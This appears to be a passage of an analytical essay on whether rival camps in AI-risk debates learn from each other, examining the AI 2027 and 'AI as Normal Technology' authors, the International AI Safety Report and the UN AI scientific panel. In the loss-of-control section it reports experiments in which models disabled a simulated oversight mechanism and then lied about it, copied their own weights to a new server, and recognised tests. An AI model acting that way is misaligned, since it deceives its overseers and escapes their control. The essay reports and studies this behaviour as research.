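| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | A far more important technology will follow very quickly | Slow adoption will limit the pace, as with earlier technologies |

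The word "probably" made it easier to agree, as the climate panel's "likely" did. Someone who gives strong AGI a 45% chance of arriving before 2029 and someone who gives it a 1% chance can both accept that it "probably" won't.

The agreements on policy were more substantial. Both sides wanted companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, governments to build their own expertise, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They agreed that AI should not autonomously control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also thought that a rapid, secret increase in AI's capabilities would be dangerous, however likely they thought it was.

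The two groups accepted some of these policies for different reasons. For instance, both said society should not rely only on alignment, meaning training AI to behave as people intend. Kapoor and Narayanan think other ways of controlling AI will work well. The *AI 2027* authors fear alignment will fail and expect the other controls to fail too once AI is far more capable than people.

The essay left out perhaps the biggest policy dispute, which is whether to slow AI development or restrict who can have powerful systems. Kapoor and Narayanan had told policymakers to reject nonproliferation, while the AI Futures Project had defended treaties between countries and limits on companies. Leaving this out was reasonable in an essay about common ground, but it makes the two groups look closer on policy than they were.

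### What automated AI research would lead to

The main remaining disagreement was about what happens if AI automates AI research. *AI 2027* predicts a feedback loop, in which better AI does better research and so produces still better AI. On this view, slow adoption elsewhere would hardly affect the loop, since AI companies face little regulation and are quick to use their own models. Once these companies have superintelligence, they can use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

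Kapoor and Narayanan think the important limits lie outside AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which society won't allow companies to speed up without limit. Their example is self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because road testing had to be safe. The AI Futures Project answered that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently from data would need much less testing. The dispute is therefore partly about how much real-world experience future AI will need, which is a narrower question than whether AI is "normal" and easier to answer.

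Whether AI research can automate itself is therefore more of a crux for one side than for the other. Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect it to happen soon and denied that it would lead to superintelligence if it did. They conceded only that their whole thesis would then be more likely to be wrong. A reader of the joint essay asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The essay does not list such evidence, although its authors said they were working together on measurements that could distinguish the two futures.

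### Why such debates stall

Kapoor and Narayanan blame the difficulty on differing worldviews, each with its own vocabulary and way of reading evidence. For example, they predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. The AI Futures Project replied that there was no evolutionary pressure for people to become as good at forecasting as possible. But Kapoor and Narayanan had meant people equipped with data and computers, so they considered this point about biology irrelevant. They also complained that the AI Futures Project kept asking them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, which they consider meaningful only within its worldview.

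The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI at RAND, an American policy research organisation, aims instead to get past disagreements over definitions and consider real-world implications. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn a polarised debate into work on concrete strategies. They propose aiming for an environment in which people living with AI keep meaningful control over their lives, and for enough international stability to build that environment. Yuan (2026), who summarised their paper for Chinese readers, describes the debate as between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat. According to Yuan, this argument obscures the question of how humanity can keep its freedom to choose.

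The joint essay supports both explanations to some extent. Agreeing on a definition of strong AGI made several other agreements possible. But Kapoor and Narayanan still thought that nobody could build such a system in a laboratory, because it would need long experience of the real world. No definition could settle that question. RAND's approach could help rivals work towards the same goals even if neither ever persuades the other.

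### Discovered agreement or learning?

Rivals discover agreement when they find out they already believed the same thing. Each may learn something about the other, but neither changes their mind about AI. To distinguish this from cross-coalition learning, we can ask whether both sides would have accepted the same statement before they met.

The participants probably would have supported most of the policies before the workshop. The AI Futures Project noted in its reply that many of the recommendations in *AI as Normal Technology* mirrored its own, including transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Those recommendations dated from April 2025, three months before the workshop. The participants' surprise also suggests that they had overestimated how much they disagreed about the near future. Correcting that mistake is useful and could count as policy-oriented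 learning if it made them more willing to support each other's proposals, but it isn't evidence that anyone was persuaded about AI.

At least one agreement, the forecast about 2029, did depend on a change of belief. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, so he probably thought then that strong AGI was more likely than not to arrive before 2029. By November his median was 2030, so he could agree that it probably would not.

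The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians over several years, often with reasons, so readers can check what caused this change. The table combines these medians with their later updates.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Work on their first forecasting model |
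| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and evidence that AI had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding than they expected |

Neither man credited Kapoor or Narayanan with any of these changes. When Kokotajlo gave his new median in August 2025, he mentioned a good conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and recommended Greenblatt's view. If that conversation influenced him, he was learning from an ally. The team had also acknowledged some mistakes that an outside critic found in its first model, so skeptics of its forecasts may have had some influence too.

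Any influence of the CSET workshop is most likely to appear in the new model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the old model had, mainly because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. The authors said that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had. Their new estimate was closer to Kapoor and Narayanan's position on the workshop's subject, but they didn't attribute it to the workshop, and neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland is recorded as attending. Larsen did attend, and his median moved from 2031 to 2033, but the published history doesn't cover his reasons.

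It is even harder to test whether Kapoor and Narayanan learned anything, because they had no median date to revise. They regard numerical estimates of AI risk as too poorly grounded to guide policy, and the AI Futures Project said it had been unable to get a specific timeline from them.

### What both sides wrote in 2026

The *AI 2027* authors soon moved back towards earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the change to new models and METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research soon. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again, after adding forecasting methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

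A much larger change followed on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expected that AI would make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028, and called for an urgent pause or slowdown.

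Given these odds, the *AI 2027* authors could hardly still agree, as a group, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The one agreement that clearly required a change of belief had lasted about a year, too short to count as learning under the framework even if Kapoor and Narayanan had caused the change. The two sides' agreement hadn't made the forecast more reliable either. Todd found that forecasters generally underestimated progress over this period, and that company leaders were among the few who overestimated it.

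On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study AI's effects and the obstacles to them. They sorted responses to AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles seriously, and placed themselves among the few who do both. In their view, AI company leaders who expect superintelligence to overcome these obstacles share a worldview with some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Their description of these critics fits the *AI 2027* authors fairly well, although the essay doesn't name them.

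Kapoor and Narayanan's priorities had changed somewhat. In 2025 they explained that they said little about self-improving AI because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. In 2026 the first question on their research agenda was how to measure progress towards self-improving AI. Years of debate with people who consider it the central issue may have contributed to this change. But they had already hoped to measure such progress before the joint essay came out, and they said they took the subject seriously because their model of progress differed from the usual one. Their first tests also supported their existing view, since expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

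Those tests are part of CRUX, a project that Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. The paper's 18 authors include Steve Newman, who helped run or write up the CSET workshop, but nobody from the *AI 2027* team, so the tests don't appear to be the shared measurements the two groups promised.

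## The International AI Safety Report

Narayanan and Kapoor have also worked on the International AI Safety Report, a much larger document, alongside people who fear that AI could end humanity. It summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Governments agreed to support it at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). His team published an interim edition in May 2024, a full one in January 2025, two short updates late that year and a second full edition in February 2026.

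### Who writes it and who settles disputes

The UK government announced that the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired the project's principles, but governments have much less power over this text than over the IPCC's summaries. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair makes the final decisions on the scope, the wording and the membership of the writing group. He also appoints senior advisers to guide the writers. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit can nominate one expert to an advisory panel. The UN and the EU have also had nominees since the interim edition, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has had one since January 2025. The panel comments on drafts and should meet at least twice per edition, but it doesn't approve the text line by line.

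When panel members disagree, the chair and a British secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. Members who still object to the near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Writers and senior advisers don't have this option under the procedures.

In other respects the professional norms are strong. Under the procedures, writers should draw on experts with a breadth of views, state where experts agree, and explain where and why they disagree. Contributors should also be open about their interests. The writers are not allowed to recommend policies, which removes the question of who should act, a main subject of policy core beliefs. The remaining questions are mostly factual, so rivals should find it easier to learn from each other. But readers can't tell from the text whether anyone changed their mind about policy.

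The report isn't good evidence of anyone's views on the facts either. According to a disclaimer in the first two editions, the text does not represent the views of the chair or any particular contributor. The 2026 edition weakens this slightly to "does not necessarily represent". A contributor may therefore disagree with any given sentence, whereas the joint essay's writers all endorsed every sentence in it.

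### Which rivals took part

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, are among the best-known members of the catastrophic-risk camp. They and Bengio signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Narayanan and Kapoor are among the best-known critics of the emphasis on catastrophic risk. Hinton, Russell, Narayanan and Kapoor all appear in both full editions of the report.

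| Contributor | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvind Narayanan | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Sayash Kapoor | Not listed | Writer | Writer |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Not listed | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |

People closer to the AI ethics camp also contributed. Alondra Nelson, who worked on a proposed AI bill of rights at the White House, was a senior adviser to all three editions. Deborah Raji, known for auditing biased algorithms, helped write the first two. In his blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio described the senior advisers as having a wide range of views and backgrounds, and the list of advisers supports that description.

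It is less clear how much these people argued with each other. The procedures require the panel to meet, but not the senior advisers, who could do their job by commenting on drafts. A writer might then receive a rival's objection as one comment among hundreds and never have to answer it in front of colleagues. The forum hypothesis relies partly on people having to answer objections this way.

Companies had a smaller role, and at first none. Bengio explained in the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), that he had excluded company representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence. Fourteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, reviewed the next edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). Eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition, this time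 including OpenAI. If the catastrophic-risk and AI ethics camps are allies in a single coalition for stricter regulation, the company reviewers would include some of that coalition's few opponents in the process. But reviewers only comment, and the writers and chair decide what to accept.

The United States seems to have dropped out of the panel. An official from its Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the first two editions, but the country is not among the nominators listed in the 2026 edition. In between, Vice President J.D. Vance gave a speech in Paris that signalled a shift in policy from AI safety to AI opportunity, as Ali recounts in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. Whatever the reason for the absence, a government that had moved towards the accelerationists' position no longer had a listed nominee to argue for it.

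### What successive editions contain on loss of control

Comparing the editions' assessments of the same questions is the closest available substitute for asking contributors what they believe. The table gives the main assessments in the interim edition and the two full editions, the second by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

| Edition | Experts' views on loss of control | Biological misuse | Disagreement among contributors |
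|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Implausible, likely, or a low-likelihood risk worth considering | No clear current threat | On "several questions, minor and major" |
| January 2025 | Implausible, likely, or a modest-likelihood risk worth attention | Growing evidence that AI lowers some barriers | On "several questions, minor and major" |
| February 2026 | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention | AI matches or beats experts on many relevant tests, but the effect on real risk is very uncertain | On "some points" |

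The evidence on loss of control changed more than the range of expert opinion did. The 2024 report relied heavily on theory, such as mathematical models in which idealised AI agents resist interference with their goals. It warned that these results might not apply to real systems. It also said that experts' disagreement would be hard to resolve because they had no agreed method for estimating how likely loss of control was.

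By January 2025, the International AI Safety Report could cite an outside organisation's finding, in tests, that OpenAI's o1 model had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", which means pursuing goals by evading human oversight. The report called the overall advance in such abilities modest.

The 2026 edition describes many more experiments. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server. Models had also become better at recognising tests, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed until after release. However, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents still failed at long tasks and did not behave in these ways consistently outside the laboratory.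 They concluded that systems at the time could not cause a loss of control.

The experts described in the 2026 edition still ranged from those who thought loss of control implausible to those who thought it a serious possibility. The framework would predict this disagreement, since the danger of losing control of AI is close to a policy core belief. But the wording is too loose to confirm the prediction. It would be true as long as one expert remained on each side, so it could have stayed the same even if nine in ten sceptics had changed their minds between editions.

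The small changes in wording are just as hard to interpret. A "low-likelihood" risk became a "modest-likelihood" one in January 2025, which might reflect a real shift in opinion or just redrafting. Only 13 of the 28 members of the January 2025 writing group were among the 33 writers of 2026, so turnover may explain some later changes. The definition of loss of control also became stricter, changing from a situation in which society could no longer meaningfully constrain some AI agents in the 2024 version to one in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible in the 2026 version. Someone could therefore have put the risk at 10% under the first definition and 5% under the second without changing her mind.

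The International AI Safety Report made progress in breaking the dispute over loss of control into parts. The January 2025 edition divided the question in two: whether AI will become able to undermine human control, and whether it would use that ability. The 2026 edition added a third part, whether people will deploy such AI where it has the access and permissions to do serious harm. It also gave two of the sceptics' reasons, that AI will never have the necessary abilities and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A worried expert who accepts that monitoring is the weak point in her case can look for evidence about it, which is a much narrower question than whether humanity will lose control. The editions therefore contain better material for learning between rivals, but they don't show that any learning took place.

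### What they contain on biological misuse

The text on biological weapons changed much more. The interim edition found no clear evidence that AI helped people obtain dangerous pathogens more than the internet did. Few studies had tested this, and their results were mixed.

Eight months later, Bengio's January 2025 edition gave a much more worrying assessment. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o had correctly answered 15% of questions about releasing biological weapons, and o1 had correctly answered 80%. Reviewers also preferred o1's plans for making such weapons to plans by people with relevant PhDs 72% of the time. OpenAI raised its rating of the biological risk from "low" to "medium", although it had not tested whether o1 helped novices.

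In 2026 the International AI Safety Report cited a study in which a later OpenAI model, o3, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. It also cited an Anthropic study in which people with AI did substantially better than people with only the internet at harmless tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies of this kind had found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used older models. By then, several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Some experts still argued that the difficulty of getting equipment and materials and doing the laboratory work would stop most novices.

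All three editions use roughly the same test, which is how much AI adds to what people could already do with the internet. Kapoor has long argued for this test, which he calls marginal risk. He told Ali that a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had shown how a chatbot could help someone create a biological weapon, but that Wikipedia had all the same information. The interim edition used the internet as a baseline before Kapoor joined, so he can't have introduced it as a contributor. But it helps that a prominent sceptic and the people most worried about biological weapons accept the same test, because an experiment can then prove either side wrong.

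The 2024 and 2026 assessments of biological risk are about different AI systems. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that contributors changed their minds about biological risk while holding on to their views on loss of control, although that would fit the framework well, since how much a chatbot helps a novice is a secondary belief. An expert could have thought in 2024 that GPT-4 added little to what a novice could find on the internet, and in 2026 that newer models added a lot, and been right both times. She would have learned about new models without giving up any earlier belief. Most of the new evidence also came from companies' own tests, which she could have read without joining the project.

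The two updates of late 2025 were meant to keep up with this kind of change. In his foreword to the October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) wrote that the field was moving too quickly for one report a year. He said that AI's new ability to reason step by step and work alone for longer had created challenges for biological security, cybersecurity and oversight of AI. In the November update, which covered safeguards, Bengio (2025) welcomed better methods for training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but said it was often uncertain how well these methods prevented harm. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) wrote the November update with 11 others, who did not include Kapoor. Fast updates are useful to policymakers, but a smaller group of writers has less room for disagreement.

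### Ireland's recorded dissent

The interim edition ends with a page of differing views, and both entries are by Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. In the first, he objected that the report's tone was excessively negative. He warned that readers might think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take the report less seriously. His second entry listed things to add, including AI's effects on education and democracy, ways to regulate AI, and assessments of its impact on human rights, the lack of which he called a significant omission.

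The writers seem to have responded to both objections. In *'The stakes are high': Global AI safety report highlights risks* (Silicon Republic, 2025), Seoighe said that the team in Britain had addressed Ireland's concerns about rights in later versions. Susan Leavy, an Irish researcher on AI ethics, became a senior adviser. The January 2025 edition also warns that uncertainty about AI can lead to fatalism, and emphasises that people's choices will determine its future. The interim edition made a similar point less prominently.

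This is the project's clearest case of an objection changing the text, and it came from someone speaking for researchers whose concerns were close to those of the AI ethics camp. The writers may have been persuaded that rights deserved more attention, or they may have added some material to satisfy a government's nominee, which would be ordinary negotiation. Seoighe had no particular reason to ask which it was, and his account doesn't show it.

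Neither full edition lists a section for differing views in its table of contents. The panel may have been satisfied, or members who had won changes to the draft may have seen no point in recording their remaining disagreements. We can infer little from this about Narayanan, Kapoor, Hinton and Russell, since only panel members could record a dissent.

### The narrower scope of 2026

The second full edition covers only "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The January 2025 edition had sections on 13 kinds of risk. Six of these no longer have their own section: bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage, market concentration, and the gap between countries that develop AI and countries that don't. The second edition keeps the other seven and adds a section on human autonomy, which covers people's growing reliance on AI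 and AI companions.

Most of the dropped subjects are priorities of the AI ethics camp. Bengio said in 2024 that he wanted the next edition to discuss the environment and the gap between countries in more detail. It did, but the 2026 edition left both out. The 2026 edition also leaves human rights mainly to other assessments, so Ireland's success may have lasted only one edition.

Bengio gave two reasons for narrowing the report, a change that followed what he called extensive consultation. He argued that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report would complement the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which could take up the broader concerns. Both reasons are sensible, since a report that tries to cover everything may treat each subject too thinly, and the interim edition had discussed several subjects only briefly.

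Even so, the change makes the report a weaker test of learning between these two camps. They largely agree that AI can be biased or violate privacy, and the January 2025 report listed both among well-established harms. The camps mainly disagree about whether such harms deserve as much attention as a possible loss of control, and a shared report forces them to negotiate over this, if only by deciding how many pages each subject gets. With the subjects divided between two reports, neither camp has to persuade the other. The description of contributors' disagreements softened from "minor and major" questions to "some points" in 2026, which could partly reflect this division.

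The narrower scope can't explain everything, because the writers kept loss of control, the most contested subject in the series. Narayanan and Nelson also stayed on as senior advisers, so they evidently didn't consider the new scope a reason to leave.

### What contributors have said about changing their minds

Nobody appears to have surveyed contributors about their beliefs before and after they took part. The 2026 edition includes forecasts of AI's abilities developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, but these do not record how contributors' own views changed. The evidence on that is limited to a few public remarks.

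Kapoor valued the process but didn't suggest that it had changed his views. He told Ali that the report showed a global consensus on risks among experts with "wildly different opinions", and that even setting out where they disagreed was helpful, because those areas often needed more research. In the same interview, given after he had worked on the January 2025 edition, he complained that the debate had shifted from evidence-based safety to speculation about existential risk, so the edition's treatment of loss of control hadn't won him over to the catastrophic-risk camp's priorities. His contribution, on AI models that anyone can download, drew on a workshop he had helped with in 2023. Other contributors may have learned from the established position he brought to the report, but none seems to have described doing so.

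Seoighe objected to the negative tone of the interim edition in 2024, but he sounded more comfortable with the report in 2025. He told Silicon Republic that its whole point was to ask what could go wrong, so that policymakers could decide what to do about it. He may have come to accept the focus on risks, or liked the revised text better, or just been explaining the report's purpose to a journalist, as a panel member is supposed to do.

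The most explicit change of mind is Bengio's. In December 2024, after the writers had finished the first full edition, OpenAI announced results from o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought was out of reach. He took the results as evidence that AI might keep advancing quickly or even speed up. This was a change in a secondary belief, and one that was hard to admit in a report with his name on it. But he attributed the change to a company's test results, and it gave him more reason to worry about risks that already concerned him.

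## The United Nations advisory body and scientific panel on AI

Bengio narrowed the International AI Safety Report in 2026 partly because a new United Nations scientific panel could take up the broader concerns. A month later he also became co-chair of that panel. Its first report, from July 2026, covers discrimination, child safety, inequality and loss of control, bringing the priorities of the AI ethics and catastrophic-risk camps back into one document.

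### The advisory body and its proposal

The idea for the panel came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. António Guterres launched this body in 2023 to recommend ways of governing AI safely, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Both camps were represented among its 39 members, who included Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has funded research on extinction risk from AI, and Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist known for her work on bias in training data. According to Minkara (2026), the group spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that they needed a scientific basis. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue between governments.

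Rivals could agree on this proposal without persuading each other. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone and someone who thinks this fear distracts from discrimination can both want independent scientists to examine the evidence, each expecting it to support their own view. The advisory body also surveyed experts on how much various AI risks worried them, but a single survey can't show whether anyone's view changed.

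### How governments set up the panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States demanded a vote on a different resolution that day, but not on this one. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must publish an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it, and they must not cover military AI.

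Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted a way for governments to guide the panel, which richer countries fiercely opposed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a council that could amend the text by a two-thirds majority and record dissent in footnotes. The resolution includes no such council, and the United Nations' *FAQ* confirms that the panel's findings need no UN approval. The panel therefore avoids the line-by-line negotiations of the climate panel, but has no formal place for dissent.

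The resolution also doesn't specify how members should settle disagreements among themselves. Oweke says that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and accepted a vague text, which left the panel to write its own rules. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how to manage differences of opinion and to publish the procedure.

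### The vote and the members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. An earlier draft of the resolution would have had an independent committee choose among them, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, but the final version had the Secretary-General propose a complete list. The United States then asked for a vote on his list. The General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 member states did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia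 and China.

The American delegate called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to a state-owned bank.

At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who campaigns against disinformation. The other members' backgrounds vary widely, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Sonia Livingstone studies children's rights online, Mark Coeckelbergh is a philosopher of AI ethics, and Bilal Mateen trained as a doctor. Many others are computer scientists. Four members work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, so company researchers helped write this report, whereas Bengio had excluded them from writing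 his earlier one.

It is less clear that the members were rivals. Bengio is the only one widely known for warning that AI could end humanity, and no member appears from their biography to be an accelerationist. Livingstone and Coeckelbergh have different priorities from Bengio's, but that doesn't mean they are in dispute with him. Ressa has described the members as people who had never worked together, and there is little sign that they had argued in public before. Conflict was probably low, at least between the camps, so the conflict hypothesis predicts little learning between them.

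### A report in a month and a half

The panel had almost four months between its first meeting and publication. Members met in person for three days and held more than 60 virtual meetings. At the launch briefing on 1 July, Ressa said they wrote the text in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. By comparison, the climate panel takes years and sends its drafts out for two rounds of comments.

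The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites almost 400 sources, and its authors had to disclose their interests to the UN when they applied, both signs of professional norms. But the panel says it has yet to consult widely with outside experts, so its members had less reason to fear that a reviewer would catch a weak argument. The panel plans a full report for 2027.

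According to a disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus" and no member is expected to endorse every point. But at the briefing, Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on" and said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. The two descriptions can't both be literally true, because every member would accept every point in a minimum they all agreed on.

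Neither description implies that anyone learned from a rival. If the report contains only what all 40 members accept, they could have written it by keeping the beliefs they already shared. If it contains points that some members reject, those members may have let colleagues include them in return for including points of their own. Ressa's remark about negotiation is more interesting, because some members presumably resisted a claim at first and accepted it later. But she didn't say which claims these were, or whether evidence or softer wording persuaded the members. People with very different estimates can accept the panel's statement that the gap between AI's abilities and society's means of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" as easily as they can accept the climate panel's "likely".

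### Where the report records disagreement

The General Assembly asked only for a synthesis of existing research, but the panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. The panel records disagreements between studies, forecasts and unnamed experts, but never reports any among its own members.

| Question | What the panel recorded |
|---|---|
| Does AI cost young people jobs? | In the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by about 15% relative to others; Danish studies found almost no effect on employment |
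| How much will AI add to the economy? | Forecasts range from less than 1% more productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if AI automates everything |
| Has AI interfered with elections? | Some experts link recent cases to AI, and others contest this |
| Will AI help terrorists make biological weapons? | AI is lowering the expertise they need, but the actual risk is poorly understood |
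| Could people lose control of AI? | The risk "grows significantly" as AI acts more independently; no opposing view |

The last row is the most surprising, because loss of control divides experts more than almost anything else in the report. Every edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired, noted that some experts find loss of control implausible. The UN panel left this out, and did not include loss of control among the seven areas, such as jobs, biological weapons and the environment, in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

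Bengio acknowledged more disagreement when he spoke to journalists. He said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence for it, and that AI improving itself was "just one plausible scenario". The chapter on AI's trajectory instead presents self-improving systems as where the field is ultimately heading. The report's length, under 60 pages, may explain part of the difference, but the table shows that the panel did include the disputes among economists.

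The sharpest criticism came a week after the panel published its report, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026). Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel. She and her coauthors argued that the panel had played down its disagreements. They thought 40 experts from different fields should expect to disagree, and that the panel's value lies in making those disagreements visible. They wanted it to publish how it defines consensus, how it treats minority views, and summaries of its meetings. The summaries could also help researchers trace changes of belief. If they showed Livingstone objecting to a paragraph on loss of control in April and defending it in May, that would be better evidence of such a change than anything now available.

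### Shared concerns or separate chapters?

If members had adopted each other's concerns, those concerns should appear outside the chapters where they obviously belong, and a few do. The security chapter lists bias, along with deception and loss of control, as a failure of alignment, a term more familiar from the catastrophic-risk camp. The panel also discusses sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, in several places. In one it treats sycophancy as an alignment failure, and in another as a danger to people in a mental health crisis, citing lawsuits over deaths. A technical researcher and an expert on children's rights can both work on this problem, and each has evidence that the other needs.

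The co-chairs also voiced each other's concerns. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Ressa warned of risks "to our species". At the briefing, Bengio talked at length about inequality between countries and mentioned children's emotional attachment to chatbots. However, both held such views before they joined. In September 2025, Ressa had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter that warned of losing meaningful human control, and Bengio had signed it. Since 2024, Bengio had wanted his own report to include more about the gap between countries.

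Other features of the text suggest that members divided the work. The report has seven chapters of findings, each on a separate domain. Security gets about three pages, human rights three, and child safety and culture between two and three, as might happen if each specialty were entitled to some space. The chapters on human rights and children don't mention loss of control. Because the chapters don't name their authors, the division of work is only a guess.

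The chapter on human rights and democracy also comes close to recommending policy when it states that the most urgent change in governance is to regulate the systems that persuade and manipulate people, instead of moderating individual pieces of content. Many experts would dispute that this is more urgent than, for example, testing the most capable models. A panel that had argued over every chapter would probably have softened the claim, especially since both co-chairs insisted that they were not making recommendations. The wording is easier to explain if the other members deferred to the specialists.

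The economics chapter cites a survey of forecasts in which experts disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, not about how far AI would advance. Yet Bengio told a journalist that when economists reach different conclusions, it is typically because they picture AI's future differently. He may have had other economists in mind, but if he was talking about the same dispute, he hadn't taken in a directly relevant finding from his own panel's report.

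Ressa was the only member to say at the briefing what she had learned. She said she had "learned a ton" about how few companies control the supply of AI chips, and a lot from Leslie Teo, an economist from Singapore. Nothing she said suggests that Teo was an opponent. She described gains in knowledge, which participants in the environmental forums also reported far more readily than changes of opinion.

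Tucker and colleagues accept the members' integrity but question their priorities. They complain that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, in line with the research of some prominent members, and covers existing harms and inequality in less depth. The order of topics partly supports them, because the first headline finding is that AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it. But only two of the eight headline findings are mainly about the dangers of advanced AI. The others cover subjects such as the concentration of power, neglected languages, disinformation and human rights. Their stronger criticism of the panel is that it never explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so we can't tell whether members persuaded each other about what matters most or just included a topic for each of them.

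The panel's next publications could make it clearer whether its coalitions learn from each other. It plans short briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance works, which were still to come in August (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A child safety brief would reveal little about learning if the panel's child safety experts wrote it alone, but more if technical members helped write it and were named as authors.

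### How governments received it

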